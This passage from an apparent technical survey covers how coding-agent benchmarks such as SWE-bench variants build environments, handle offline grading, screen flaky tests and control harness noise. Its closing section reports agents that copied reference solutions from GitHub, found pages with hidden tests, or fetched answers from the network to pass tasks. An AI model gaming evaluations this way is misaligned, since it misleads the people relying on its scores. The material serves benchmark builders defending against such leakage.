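Most recent pipelines use agents. Zhang and colleagues built one called RepoLaunch for SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark they planned to update monthly. It first picks out the files likely to explain the installation, such as the README and the developers' automatic testing scripts. It then chooses a base image and starts a container, where a setup agent runs commands, reads the errors and tries again. A second agent runs the tests and sends any failures back to the first. When the tests pass, RepoLaunch saves the container as the image for that task.

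RepoLaunch also deals with the tabkit problem. Pip normally gets the list of a package's versions from a public index. Zhang and colleagues put a proxy between pip and the index that lists only versions released by the date of the base commit. For the invented billing program, pip would be limited to the packages available in March 2021 and would install tabkit 2.4. The date limit also applies to indirect dependencies, so pip would install the version of unitext from that month too. The developers may have used slightly older versions, and the proxy doesn't affect system packages, which come from elsewhere, but the method requires no knowledge of the project. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026) uses a similar proxy to turn the problem into tasks. It leaves a project's code unchanged, moves the package date forward, and tests whether a model can adapt the code to the newer packages.

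Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, apply one procedure to 20 languages, mainly to produce tasks for training:

1. A language model writes a base Dockerfile for each language, with the compiler or interpreter and common tools. Large languages get several, such as separate ones for Java 11, 17 and 21.
2. An agent receives the repository as it was for the newest candidate task. It reads the documentation, installs the project and revises its commands until the test suite runs.
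3. The pipeline runs the installation and the tests again, to check that the recorded commands work.
4. A language model reads the test output and writes a parser for it. If the parser fails on other output from the same repository, the model writes another, up to five times.
5. The pipeline reuses the commands for every other task from that repository. It then looks for fail-to-pass tests as SWE-bench does, but runs the full test suite.

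In languages such as C++, the commands also have to recompile the program after a patch. Otherwise the tests would run the old program, and every correct patch would fail.

The base recipes do not fully pin the software environment. The Julia recipe sets the processor type and time zone, but it identifies its starting image by a tag and installs about a dozen system packages without specifying their versions. The team instead pins the environment by publishing ready-made images.

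Setting up each repository only once saves computing, but commands that work for a project's newest task may fail on a version from years earlier. SWE-bench-Live avoids this by building an environment for every task. *MEnvAgent* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reuses existing environments where it can. It looks for one that already works for the same version of the project or, failing that, for a slightly newer version, and an agent then adds whatever is missing. Together with other changes to the agents, this cut the average time per task by 43% compared with an earlier system, SWE-Factory.

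### How often agents succeed

Early results were poor. In *EnvBench* (2025), the best of three methods configured 6.69% of Python repositories and 29.47% of repositories in Java and related languages. SetUpAgent, the system in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025), obtained working environments for 20–30% of repositories and, within those repositories, for 55–75% of the tasks.

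Multi-Docker-Eval, by Fu and colleagues, is a stricter test with 334 issues from 40 repositories in nine languages. For each issue, an agent system received the repository, the issue and the reference patch. It had to produce a container and a test script that failed on the old code and passed on the patched code. The best of ten models succeeded on 37.7% of the tasks. On average across the models, SWE-Builder, the agent system from SWE-Factory, succeeded on 30.6% and RepoLaunch on 8.9%.

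Failed container builds were the most common cause of failure, at 36% of SWE-Builder's attempts. In another 18% the agents produced no usable test script, and in 13% the script passed on the unpatched code. The last two are failures to write a test, but agents don't need to write tests for a benchmark like SWE-bench because the developers' tests already exist. Multi-Docker-Eval therefore understates how often these agents can set up a project for such a benchmark.

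RepoLaunch's developers report a far better result. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RepoLaunch*, give a build success rate of 78%, nearly nine times the figure from Fu and colleagues. Several differences contribute, though nobody has separated them:

- Li and colleagues count a build as successful if most of the project's tests pass, without requiring a test that reproduces the issue.
- They tested a version that they had developed for another year, and mostly with a stronger model. Fu and colleagues used the older version, and had to automate two of its manual steps themselves.
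- Some of their tests used tasks from existing benchmarks, which people had already managed to build.

On 152 tasks of that last kind, RepoLaunch built 79.6% with its usual model and 90.8% with Claude Sonnet 5, so the choice of model alone makes a sizeable difference. Other success rates from 2026 also vary widely, and they mean little without knowing how success was defined. MEnvAgent averaged 38.4% on 1,000 tasks in ten languages, by the same fail-then-pass standard as Multi-Docker-Eval but with the developers' tests supplied. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 75% on 112 tasks, where a language model judged whether the setup had worked.

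Making more attempts also helps. Badertdinov and colleagues ran setup systems ten times on 103 tasks whose correct setup they knew, and counted a setup as successful only if it produced exactly the right fail-to-pass tests. A fixed sequence of steps succeeded 12.1% of the time with one attempt and 15.7% with ten. An agent that could react to errors improved from 25.8% to 58.8%. To save computing, the team made only one attempt per repository when it built its dataset, and setup succeeded for about 20% of the repositories.

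### Failures in a fresh container

An agent's report that a setup works is weak evidence that it does. In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) had agents build 198 benchmark tasks of four kinds, including program repair. Each agent worked in stages, and after each stage the system ran the agent's scripts in a new container. For 108 of the 198 tasks, at least one stage that had worked in the agent's container failed in the new one.

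A container changes as an agent works in it. In one of EnvPilot's records, a Rust project would not build because the system library `libgcc_s.so.1` was missing, and `apk add libgcc` fixed it. If an agent runs that command while exploring but leaves it out of the final script, the script works in the agent's container, where the library is now installed, and fails in a new one without it. Compiled files from an earlier attempt can hide a fault in the same way. Of the 170 failures that Bouzenia and Pradel counted, 82 came from builds that relied on such leftovers and 47 from test scripts that did not work in the new container.

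The agents then had to correct their scripts, and the system accepted a task only once everything worked in a fresh container. Without such checks the results were much worse. When Bouzenia and Pradel gave the same specifications and model to Codex, a general coding agent from OpenAI, only 10 of its 200 tasks met all the criteria. Many failed for reasons unrelated to their environments, because they were duplicates or lacked required files. But of the 91 that were complete and otherwise acceptable, only 30 could be built.

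RepoLaunch avoids the problem differently, by saving the agent's container as an image, so the leftovers become part of the environment. The image will work, but the list of commands that produced it may not be enough to rebuild it.

Even in a fresh container, a build recipe can also stop working if the files or tools it depends on change. When Bouzenia and Pradel ran existing tools on 196 finished tasks, seven of the tasks were unusable, in some cases because outside files had disappeared or pip had become incompatible. They advise keeping snapshots of the containers.

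### Whether an offline environment is fair

Some tasks download packages while the tests run, so their grades depend on outside servers. Cutting off the network during grading removes that dependence. A builder who does this usually checks that the reference patch still passes and that an empty patch still fails. If both checks succeed, the image probably contains everything a solution needs.

The check proves this only for the reference patch. Another correct patch may use a library that the reference patch does not, or a different version of a shared library. Offline, that patch fails to build, and the verifier grades it the same as a wrong patch.

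Ding and colleagues measured how often this happens in SWE-Bench Pro. They took patches that had passed the official evaluation, which had network access, and graded them again with the network off. As a control, they also ran each patch with a local copy of the packages it requested. Of the 281 patches they could evaluate, 222 were in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. The offline and control environments were identical for these patches, so the results provide no evidence either way. The other 59 were in Go, whose tools may download packages when the tests run. The offline environment rejected none of them.

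Zero rejections out of 59 leaves room for a fairly high rate. If each patch has the same chance $p$ of rejection, independently of the others, the probability of seeing none among $n$ patches is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/59} \approx 4.95\%.$$

Ding and colleagues had planned to test for a rate of 3%, but ruling that out would have taken 99 such patches. Their 59 patches also came from only 25 tasks, and patches for the same task often need the same modules. Counting tasks instead of patches gives an upper limit of 11.3% for the share of tasks with a rejection. The team excluded another 13 Go patches because it could not evaluate them, and some of those may have needed the network. Results for a second batch of tasks were inconclusive because a reference patch crashed intermittently.

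The evidence against the argument comes from a smaller set of tasks, which the researchers chose because problems were likely there. In these 11 Go tasks, the reference patch changes the version of a module. With the network off, the reference patch failed on eight of them. The researchers then added a local cache of the modules that the reference patch needs. Lego-RL, a system for training coding agents, uses this kind of cache. The reference patch then passed on all 11 tasks, so the environment was sound by the usual check. But 6 of 15 other patches that the official evaluation had accepted failed with this cache, and all six passed once the modules they needed were available.

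Several of these cases came from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. In one Flipt task, patches from three models each added a version of semver, a library for comparing version numbers, that the developers' solution did not use. All three patches solved the task by the benchmark's own standard, but the cache would have made them fail.

So the argument is wrong as a general rule, though relying on it may do little harm on most tasks. The researchers picked the 15 tasks because they expected the problem there, so the six failures can't be used to estimate how common it is overall. The 59 patches suggest that it is uncommon elsewhere. A builder can easily check for it by running previously accepted patches in the new environment, and should start with tasks whose reference patch changes a dependency.

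One way to make an offline environment fairer is to tell the model what is available, so that adding a library breaks a stated rule. Dan and colleagues did something similar for five tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, whose instructions now mention a fact such as the lack of network access or the exact version of a dependency. Another way is to supply each submitted patch with the modules it declares before running the tests. All six rejected patches passed once this was done. The supplied modules must exclude later versions of the project itself, since those may contain the fix.

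While an agent works on a SWE-Bench Pro V2 task, its container can reach only the model. The benchmark reopens the network for grading because, according to Ding and colleagues, some Go tasks download modules when the tests run. The agent cannot use this connection because its patch is graded in a fresh container. Reopening the network avoids rejecting a patch because it needs an unforeseen module, but grading then depends on the servers that supply the modules, and a correct patch still fails if a module disappears or a server is down.

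### Projects that never enter a benchmark

A project that nobody can build cannot supply tasks, and many candidates drop out. Badertdinov and colleagues tried to set up about 21,700 repositories, and 4,006 yielded at least one task with a fail-to-pass test. Li and colleagues lost fewer. Of their 3,320 Linux candidates in six language groups, 2,418 got a working build, test command and parser. More than half of those then dropped out for lack of a fail-to-pass test, and Li and colleagues think this was mostly because the pull requests really had none.

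Some kinds of project are especially likely to be left out. SWE-rebench V2 requires everything to fit into one container, which excludes systems that rely on several services or an external database. Its setup agent is also instructed to stop if a project needs a password or a private package source. RepoLaunch allowed 30 minutes per command, and many of its failures were large projects that ran out of time or memory. Li and colleagues believe that most of these would succeed with more computing resources.

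Benchmark builders add to the skew by filtering repositories before any agent starts. Guo and colleagues considered only repositories with more than 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and more than 200 forks, issues and pull requests, to avoid projects whose own defects would break the build. For widely used languages, Badertdinov and colleagues required 25 stars and 15 closed issues. Their filter kept about 20% of the repositories and 80% of the candidate tasks. This is a sensible way to reduce the work, but it removes most small projects.

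The languages with the lowest success rates differ by tool. The table shows SWE-Builder's average success rate over ten models in Multi-Docker-Eval, and the share of candidates for which RepoLaunch produced a working build, test command and parser in the study by Li and colleagues. The two columns measure different things, so only the order of languages within each is worth comparing.

| Language | SWE-Builder | RepoLaunch |
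|---|---|---|
| Go | 54.5% | 68.7% |
| JavaScript (RepoLaunch: with TypeScript) | 41.4% | 82.2% |
| Rust | 15.9% | 58.5% |
| C++ (RepoLaunch: with C) | 11.4% | 71.2% |
| Java | 10.8% | 73.2% |

Java comes last in one column and second in the other. Multi-Docker-Eval has only four or five projects per language, so part of the difference may be chance. Still, a pipeline built on SWE-Builder would produce a benchmark with plenty of Go and very little Java, for reasons unrelated to how much Java people write. Reporting scores by language reduces this problem but does not correct for projects missing *within* a language.

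The projects that can be built tend to be popular and well documented, and to use conventional tools. Models have probably seen more code like this in training, and good documentation helps agents as much as it helps people, so scores are likely to be higher than they would be on ordinary company software. None of these studies measures the effect, which is hard to measure directly because tests cannot be run on a project that cannot be built. A benchmark builder could get some idea of it by allowing ten setup attempts per repository and comparing models' scores on projects that built at once with those on projects that needed many tries.

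Benchmarks with ready-made environments also don't test whether a model can get a project running, which is part of a programmer's job. Li and colleagues cite GitTaskBench, which gives agents bare repositories and found that they failed to get a working environment in 65% of cases. Leaving setup out is reasonable for a benchmark of bug fixing, because a failed installation would otherwise look like a failure to fix the bug.

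## Keeping only tests whose results repeat

Once a task has a working environment, the benchmark builder must choose which tests decide the grade. A large project can have thousands of tests, and some fail for reasons unrelated to the task. SWE-bench sorted them by running them before and after applying the reference patch. Builders who want stable grades also repeat the runs and remove any test whose result changes.

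### Deriving the lists by running the tests

*SWE-Bench++*, by Lilin Wang, Lucas Ramalho and colleagues at the company Turing, describes an automated pipeline that runs tests on three states of each repository, the two that SWE-bench uses and the untouched repository.

| State | Contents |
|---|---|
| Base | The repository just before the pull request |
| Before | Base plus the pull request's changes to test files |
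| After | The whole pull request |

If the Before state builds, the pipeline sorts the tests as SWE-bench does, but often it doesn't build. Suppose a pull request adds a function `exportCSV` to a Go program, with tests that call it. The function does not exist in the Before state, so compilation fails and no test in that package runs. Without Before results to compare with the After results, most pipelines would discard the task as broken. SWE-Bench++ takes this kind of build failure as evidence that the feature was missing, and counts every newly added test that passes in the After state as a fail-to-pass test. The older tests still build in the Base state, so running them there can show which ones passed before the change.

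This rule lets in many more feature requests. They made up 38.5% of the issues in a sample of 488 SWE-Bench++ tasks, against about 9% in SWE-bench. But a new test goes on the fail-to-pass list without ever having run on the old code, so it may check something that already worked. A model also has to use the name `exportCSV` to pass, which is why SWE-bench tried to remove such tasks. SWE-Bench++ uses a language model to find names that the tests need and the issue omits, and adds them to the instruction.

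The pipeline reads test results from printed output, which differs between test frameworks. It first tries fixed patterns for common frameworks such as pytest and Maven. If none fits, a language model writes a parser and corrects it if it crashes or reports an implausible number of tests. The pipeline then has a language model change an assertion (a line that states what a result should be) so that a test must fail, and accepts the parser only if it reports that failure. Without these generated parsers, the benchmark would have about 16% fewer tasks.

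The check catches a parser that reports everything as a pass, but it may miss one that mixes up test names. Dan and colleagues found such a fault in SWE-Bench Pro's parser for the JavaScript framework Jest. It cut off each test's title at the first parenthesis, so two tests with titles like "parses dates (UTC)" and "parses dates (local)" would get the same name. In 47 tasks the parser also assigned tests to the wrong file and dropped failures. A parser can also fail on a correct log. Ding and colleagues ran a newer version of the grading software on 6,006 archived SWE-bench logs, but it found no usable results in any of them because the logs lacked two marker lines that the newer version requires around the test output. After the researchers added the lines, all 6,006 grades matched those of the older version.

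SWE-Bench++ builds each environment three times and runs the reference patch three times in separate containers. It discards the whole task if any test result differs. Of 137,048 candidate pull requests, 28,513 got a working environment and readable logs, and 11,133 passed all the later checks. Those checks also removed tasks with vague instructions, so the totals don't show how many tasks had unstable tests.

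### Two control runs

Builders check offline environments by confirming that the reference patch passes and an empty patch fails, and these two checks can reveal many other faults too. If the reference patch fails, other correct patches probably will too, and if the empty patch passes, an agent can get credit for doing nothing. The Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026) recommends both checks before anyone runs a model. Dan and colleagues report that the reference patch passes and the empty patch fails on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2.

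The Centre, a software research group, saw the need for these controls when it ran the reference patches for SWE-bench Verified. On its first attempt, only 454 of the 500 passed. Downloading the official images again raised that to 481. Some of the remaining failures came from proxy settings that the group's corporate network required inside each container. The group then moved to a machine outside that network and ran every reference patch ten times.

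| Result over ten runs | Tasks | Average loss for a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every time | 491 | none |
| Passed nine times | 2 | 0.04 points |
| Failed every time | 7 | 1.4 points |

A model that submitted the reference patch for every task would therefore average 98.56%. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the seven tasks that always fail. A builder who checked only for changing results would keep these tasks.

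Control runs can also show that a faulty test environment is lowering a model's score. The Centre for Software Excellence next tried FeatBench, a set of 156 tasks that ask for new features in Python projects. Over five runs, the reference patches passed only 37.3% of the time. About a third of the tasks came from one project, Conan, and failed every time, apparently because of a build setting. Partial repairs to the environments raised the reference patches' pass rate to 83.3% and GPT-5's score from 21.8% to 41.0%.

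### Why a test changes its result

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others even though nobody has changed the test or the code. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (Leal, Silva and Teixeira, 2026) and *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures* (Rafi, Sumon and colleagues, 2026) describe the usual causes. The table gives examples of these causes and adds another, the computer's resources, which matter most when an evaluator runs many tests at once.

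| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Order | One test changes a shared setting, and a later test expects the old value |
| Time | A test saves the current time twice and fails if the clock ticks over to the next second in between |
| Concurrency | A test counts recorded web requests before a background process has recorded the last one |
| Network | A test downloads a page from a site that is sometimes unavailable |
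| Randomness | A test expects a search with a random starting point to find the best answer every time |
| Resources | Parallel test processes use up the memory |

The concurrency example comes from selenium-wire, a tool that records a browser's web traffic. Its test sends two requests and then checks that the tool has recorded both. Leal and colleagues ran the test 100 times on a lightly loaded machine, and it passed every time. When they put the processor and memory under heavy load, the recording fell behind and the test failed 51 times out of 100. A test of a randomised optimiser, by contrast, failed five times without load and 11 times with it, a difference that chance could explain. Builders can therefore look for timing faults by running tests under load, but this will not help much with faults caused by randomness.

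Flaky tests are easy to confuse with tests that always fail in a particular environment. In one experiment, Ding and colleagues re-ran old SWE-bench evaluations in containers without network access. Two tasks from the documentation tool Sphinx have tests that fetch a web page, so those tests failed on every run, though they had passed in the original evaluation. The same tests would be flaky if the connection were intermittent. Rerunning a flaky test can give a correct patch another chance to pass, but it doesn't help when the test needs a network that the container lacks.

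The model's own output varies too. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. Scores based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which attempt they used. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. Better tests cannot reduce this variation, but an evaluator can separate it from variation in the test results by saving each patch and grading it again.

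### How many runs it takes

Suppose a flaky test fails with probability $p$ on each run, independently of the other runs. As with the offline patches, the chance of seeing no failure in $k$ runs is $(1-p)^k$, and a test that never fails during validation stays in the benchmark. To catch it with 95% probability, the builder needs

$$k \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p} .$$

| Failure rate | Passes 3 runs | Passes 10 runs | Runs needed to catch it with 95% probability |
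|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 99.97% | 99.9% | 29,956 |

SWE-Bench++ uses three runs, which will remove most tests that fail half the time but will miss a test with a 5% failure rate 86% of the time. Leal and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that it takes about 170 runs to be 95% confident that a passing Python test is not flaky. By the formula above, that many runs would have a 95% chance of catching a test that fails about 1.7% of the time. FeatBench shows what a short screening can miss. With the partly repaired environments, 112 of its 156 reference patches passed all of five runs, but only 66 passed every run in a series of 20.

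Rare failures add up over a long list of tests, as they would in ProgramBench. If a task has $N$ tests and each fails independently with probability $q$, a correct patch is rejected with probability

$$1-(1-q)^N .$$

If a task had 2,000 tests that each failed once in 10,000 runs, a correct patch would fail at least one of them about 18% of the time. The median SWE-bench task has only 52 tests, so at the same failure rate this would happen about 0.5% of the time.

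Running one test 29,956 times is impractical, but about 15 runs of the whole 2,000-test suite have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. A failure shows that the task is unstable, but removing the test that failed leaves the other 1,999 as unreliable as before. The builder has to find a cause of unreliability that many tests share, such as a slow machine, or grade with fewer tests.

The 18% figure is pessimistic because it assumes that tests fail independently. An overloaded machine tends to make many tests fail in the same run. If each test still fails once in 10,000 runs but the failures occur together, fewer runs contain a failure, and the verifier rejects fewer correct patches.

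### Results on a different machine

Consistent results on the benchmark builder's machine are weak evidence that a test will behave consistently on another machine. Leal and colleagues took 137 Python tests that an earlier study had found to be flaky and ran each one on their own hardware, 100 times normally and 100 times with Shaker, a tool that loads the processor and memory. Only 62 (45.3%) both passed and failed at least once. Another 61 never failed, one always failed, and 13 had too many incomplete runs to judge. Shaker found 51 flaky tests and plain repetition found 49, so the load made little difference overall.

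The different hardware may not explain the whole gap. A test that fails 1% of the time has a 13% chance of passing 200 runs in a row, so some of the 61 may fail only rarely. The researchers also ran each test alone, whereas the earlier study had run whole suites, in which tests can interfere with one another. Whatever the causes, a test that passes 100 times in a row for a benchmark builder can still be flaky on other people's machines.

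Ding and colleagues tested how much this matters for finished evaluations. They used the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code and compares the resulting versions by their SWE-bench scores. They took 1,929 evaluations of patches from 15 versions and graded each patch six more times, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one processor. They later repeated everything on a second machine, where they also tried rebuilt images.

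| Comparison | Evaluations that differed, out of 1,929 |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs with four processors | 2 |
| All six runs against the archived grade | 23 |
| Second machine against the first (majority of three runs) | 10 |
| Rebuilt images against the original images (majority of three runs) | 16 |

Flakiness was very rare. The only two unstable evaluations came from the same Sphinx task, and cutting the processor share to a sixteenth changed the majority grade only for those two. Consistent differences from the archive were more common, with 23 in total. Seven followed a correction to one task's test list, nine came from the Sphinx tests that need the network, and the last seven came from a single Django task. The Django task's patches passed all 42 runs on the first machine but failed all 42 on the second, with database errors like those in the archived logs. The researchers could not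 find the cause. Repeated runs on either machine alone would have made this task look stable.

None of these differences changed which version of the agent came first or how the three variants of the system ranked, but the gaps were large. The best version had resolved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so at least 13 grades would have had to change to produce a tie. The result is reassuring for comparisons with a gap of that size, but it offers little help when two models are a task or two apart. It also covers only three projects, Django, Sphinx and Astropy, whose tests may be more repeatable than most.

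### The harness as a source of variation

Ding and colleagues graded finished patches, so a shortage of processing power could affect only the tests. In an ordinary evaluation, the agent also works in a container, and the limits on that container can change which patch it submits. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measures this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed each container exactly that amount and stopped any container that exceeded it, even briefly. Anthropic then tried six settings, from these strict limits to no limits, with the same model, harness and tasks.

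| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount prevented most of the crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point the score rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. The higher limit also let agents use methods that need a lot of memory. In a task that involves fitting a statistical model, for example, some language models start by installing a large set of Python data packages, which exhausts the memory under strict limits, while others write the mathematics themselves and need very little. The six-point gap is partly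 noise and partly a change in what the benchmark measures.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 of the benchmark's tasks ten times each and found that increasing memory to five times the usual amount raised the score by 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of resources for each task and a higher limit at which the container stops. The two should be close enough that scores at both are statistically indistinguishable. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below three points unless the setups are known to match. That margin is sensible for Terminal-Bench but probably too cautious for SWE-bench, where a fivefold change in memory changed scores by about 1.5 points.

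The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to set the resources in version 4.0. It also gave agents eight hours per task so that the leading models rarely run out of time. Evaluators can help by publishing their settings. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* lists 8 processors and 16 GB of memory per task, with 100 minutes each for the agent and the verifier. To check its setup, the Center also tried to reproduce OpenAI's published result for GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's own scaffold. It got 54.7% instead of 57.7%, a difference that could be due to chance on 731 tasks. Badertdinov recommends such a check before any new experiment.

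The grading software can also cause failures. Dan and colleagues fixed several such faults in the code that SWE-Bench Pro's tasks share.

| Fault | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Go tests ran across the whole repository | Memory or time ran out | Test only the packages with graded tests (253 tasks) |
| Scripts ran the full test suite | Ungraded tests ran as well | Run only the graded tests (231 tasks) |
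| Pytest started up to 128 parallel processes | It crashed and reported that no tests had run | Allow at most four (239 tasks, and within Ansible's own test tool on 83) |
| The agent had edited a file that the hidden tests also change | The hidden test changes did not apply (44 runs) | Restore such files first |
| Old compiled Python files remained | The tests ran the old code | Delete the compiled files |

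These repairs left out only tests that did not count toward the grade. This reduced the load on the machine without causing any more patches to be accepted, so it does not conflict with the advice of Wang, Pradel and Liu to run all of a project's tests.

Running fewer tests does not always make results more repeatable. In FeatBench, pytest produced unexpected failures when the harness selected individual tests. The Centre for Software Excellence solved this by running whole test files and reading only the results of the listed tests. The list still needs to name individual tests. Dan and colleagues discarded 16 SWE-Bench Pro tasks whose fail-to-pass lists named an entire file, because an unrelated or flaky failure anywhere in that file would cause a correct patch to be rejected.

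### Rules for running again

The rule for rerunning tests after a suspicious failure affects the score. For example, flaky tests might reject a correct patch 18% of the time, while a wrong patch might pass 20% of the time because its bug depends on timing. The table gives the chance of grading each patch incorrectly, assuming that the runs are independent.

| Rule | Correct patch rejected | Wrong patch accepted |
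|---|---|---|
| One run | 18% | 20% |
| Up to three runs, and one pass is enough | 0.6% | 49% |
| Majority of three runs | 9% | 10% |
| Three runs, and all must pass | 45% | 0.8% |

Retrying until a run passes almost eliminates false rejections but produces many more false acceptances. In FeatBench, adding retries to the original harness raised the pass rate of the reference patches from 87.7% to 94.4%. This increase doesn't show that the benchmark became more reliable, because a control run with only correct patches can't measure how many wrong ones the retries let through.

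A majority vote reduces both errors. When the grade from the agent's own container differs from the grade in a fresh container, Dan and colleagues grade the patch twice more in fresh containers and take the majority of the three fresh grades. A vote offers little protection against a failure that almost always occurs, such as a missing network connection.

Allowing many retries does the most harm when a builder is choosing tasks. Ding and colleagues mention a training pipeline that retries a failed reference patch up to ten times. A reference patch that passes only half the time has about a 99.9% chance of getting through this check, so the unstable task stays in the dataset. A builder checking for stability should instead reject a task after any unexplained failure.

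Evaluators also need rules for when to rerun an agent. According to Badertdinov, operational problems spoil one or two model runs in SWE-rebench's monthly evaluation. It is reasonable to rerun an agent after losing the connection to the model's provider. Running out of context or making too many tool calls is usually the model's own failure, and a second attempt would raise its score unfairly. Badertdinov therefore recommends recording a separate exit status for each kind of failure and deciding explicitly which kinds justify a rerun.

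In a comparison of scaffolds, Dan and colleagues allowed one more attempt if the first had no passing grade and had either reached the 50-minute limit or crashed for infrastructure reasons. They ran the second attempt with fewer tasks in parallel. A timeout may be due to a busy machine rather than the model, but the rule also gives slow models a second chance. They applied it to every model and scaffold, which prevents favouritism but still leaves slow models with that advantage.

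### Whether to drop or repair unstable tests

Dropping flaky tests weakens a benchmark's coverage of concurrent and networked code, whose tests are more likely to be flaky than tests of arithmetic. Without those tests, a patch can introduce a race condition, a bug that depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first, and still pass. Dropping whole tasks, as SWE-Bench++ does, also leaves fewer tasks involving such code in the benchmark. A model that is poor at concurrent code would then score higher than it should.

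None of these studies measures how much coverage is lost. Python benchmarks may lose only a modest amount of their coverage of concurrent code. Leal and colleagues cite a survey in which 59% of flaky Python tests depended on the order of the tests, and a benchmark builder can keep most of those by always running the tests in the same order. Of the 31 tests in their own sample with a known cause, 19 involved randomness, six involved the network, and only three involved waiting for a background operation. Java benchmarks probably lose more, since concurrency and such waits are among the most common causes of flaky tests in Java.

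Keeping a flaky test unchanged does little to help. If a race condition makes a test fail on 5% of runs, a single grading run misses the bug 95% of the time. The test would be more useful if the evaluator ran it 100 times on both the reference patch and the submitted patch. If the reference patch failed once and the submitted patch failed 30 times, that would be good evidence of a new bug. But this requires many more test runs, and the builder has to decide how large a difference counts as a failure.

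Repairing the test often works better. Rafi and colleagues describe a test from Apache Commons Collections, a Java library, that compares two saved files. Each file contains the time to the nearest second, so the test fails if the second changes between the two saves. Adding a two-second delay makes it fail every time, which confirms the cause. The developers changed the test to compare only the first line and the number of lines, and it now passes even with the delay. It no longer checks the contents of the later lines, but it still covers the code.

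Sometimes the harness is at fault and the tests need no changes. The Centre for Software Excellence first tried to stabilise FeatBench by keeping only the 112 of its 156 tasks that had passed five runs. The other 44 had looked unstable mainly because of how the harness ran them. The Centre then moved the benchmark to a harness with better control over memory and parallel runs, installed missing packages, and separated tests that interfered with one another. The final version kept 155 tasks and 99.8% of the original tests, and its reference patches passed 99.81% of the time over ten runs.

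The objection is therefore strongest when builders drop tests before looking for the cause of the inconsistent results. Some tests will still be inconsistent because they depend on a real outside service or on a race condition in the developers' own code, and removing them is reasonable if keeping them would fail correct patches at random. Builders should publish the names of the tests they remove and the reasons, so that users can tell if a benchmark has hardly any networking tests left.

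## Keeping the answer out of reach while an agent works

Even when a task has sound tests and a stable environment, an agent can earn an undeserved pass by finding the developers' solution during the run. This is called test-time leakage, and it differs from contamination, in which the model sees the solution earlier, in its training data. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that test-time leakage can affect even tasks that are newer than the model, because the agent only needs access to the solution during the run. An evaluator can stop leakage by changing the environment, for instance by deleting a file or closing a network connection, but such changes cannot remove what the model has already learned.

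An agent with internet access could pass the Django username task by looking up the corrected pattern in Django's published source code. A model may also remember the pattern, as Gemini 3 Flash did, or a capable model could work it out. The patch might be identical in all three cases. A lookup would appear in the transcript, which records the agent's commands and their output. Running the task again with the answer out of reach would show whether the model needed to look it up. If the model passes again, it could still have used memory or skill, and no change to the environment can distinguish between them.

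While building SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub, word for word, on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub and reran those tasks, the model passed only 237. Most of the other 114 passes had presumably depended on the copying, though a few tasks may have failed by chance on the second attempt. The rerun does not establish how the model passed the 237 tasks without GitHub.

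### Where the answer can be

Sometimes the instruction contains the answer. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 passing patches that GPT-4 had produced for the original SWE-bench using the SWE-agent scaffold. For 82 of them (32.67%), the issue or its comments spelled out the solution. In one SymPy task, the issue contained the exact code needed. The share was almost the same in SWE-bench Verified, at 37 of 112 passes. This is unsurprising because the engineers who screened Verified were looking for vague issues, and an issue that includes its own solution is specific.

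Whether this is a fault depends on what the benchmark is for. Grosse's report on the Django bug includes a pattern that passes the tests, and real maintainers receive suggestions like that too. Benchmark builders can keep such tasks if they want to measure how well models handle real issues, but they have to rewrite or drop them to test whether models can find the fix themselves, as Dan and colleagues did with 22 tasks.

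The repository's history is a less visible place where an agent can find the answer. Restoring the base commit returns the working files to their old state, but later commits, including the fix, can stay in the history. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which audits training environments, reports that two collections of training tasks, SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, included the full history. In a third collection, 519 of 2,698 coding tasks still had the finished code on the main branch.

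An agent with access to the public internet can find the merged pull request, a newer release of the project, or a copy of the benchmark. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-tool company Cursor, describes an agent that found a web page with a SWE-bench task's hidden tests and reference patch. In the *Avalon-M1* audit, 11 of the 19 runs that earned full marks on SWE-rebench V2 did so by fetching something from the network.

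The environment can also accidentally reveal information. *Avalon-M1* counts 60 environments that returned some form of the reference to the model, most often through feedback text, extra data attached to a tool's output, or error messages. Jain describes a subtler clue in a task about jq, a program for processing data. The builder had installed a version of jq released after the bug was fixed, so the agent could not reproduce the bug, concluded that somebody had already solved the problem, and went looking for the solution.

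### Removing later history

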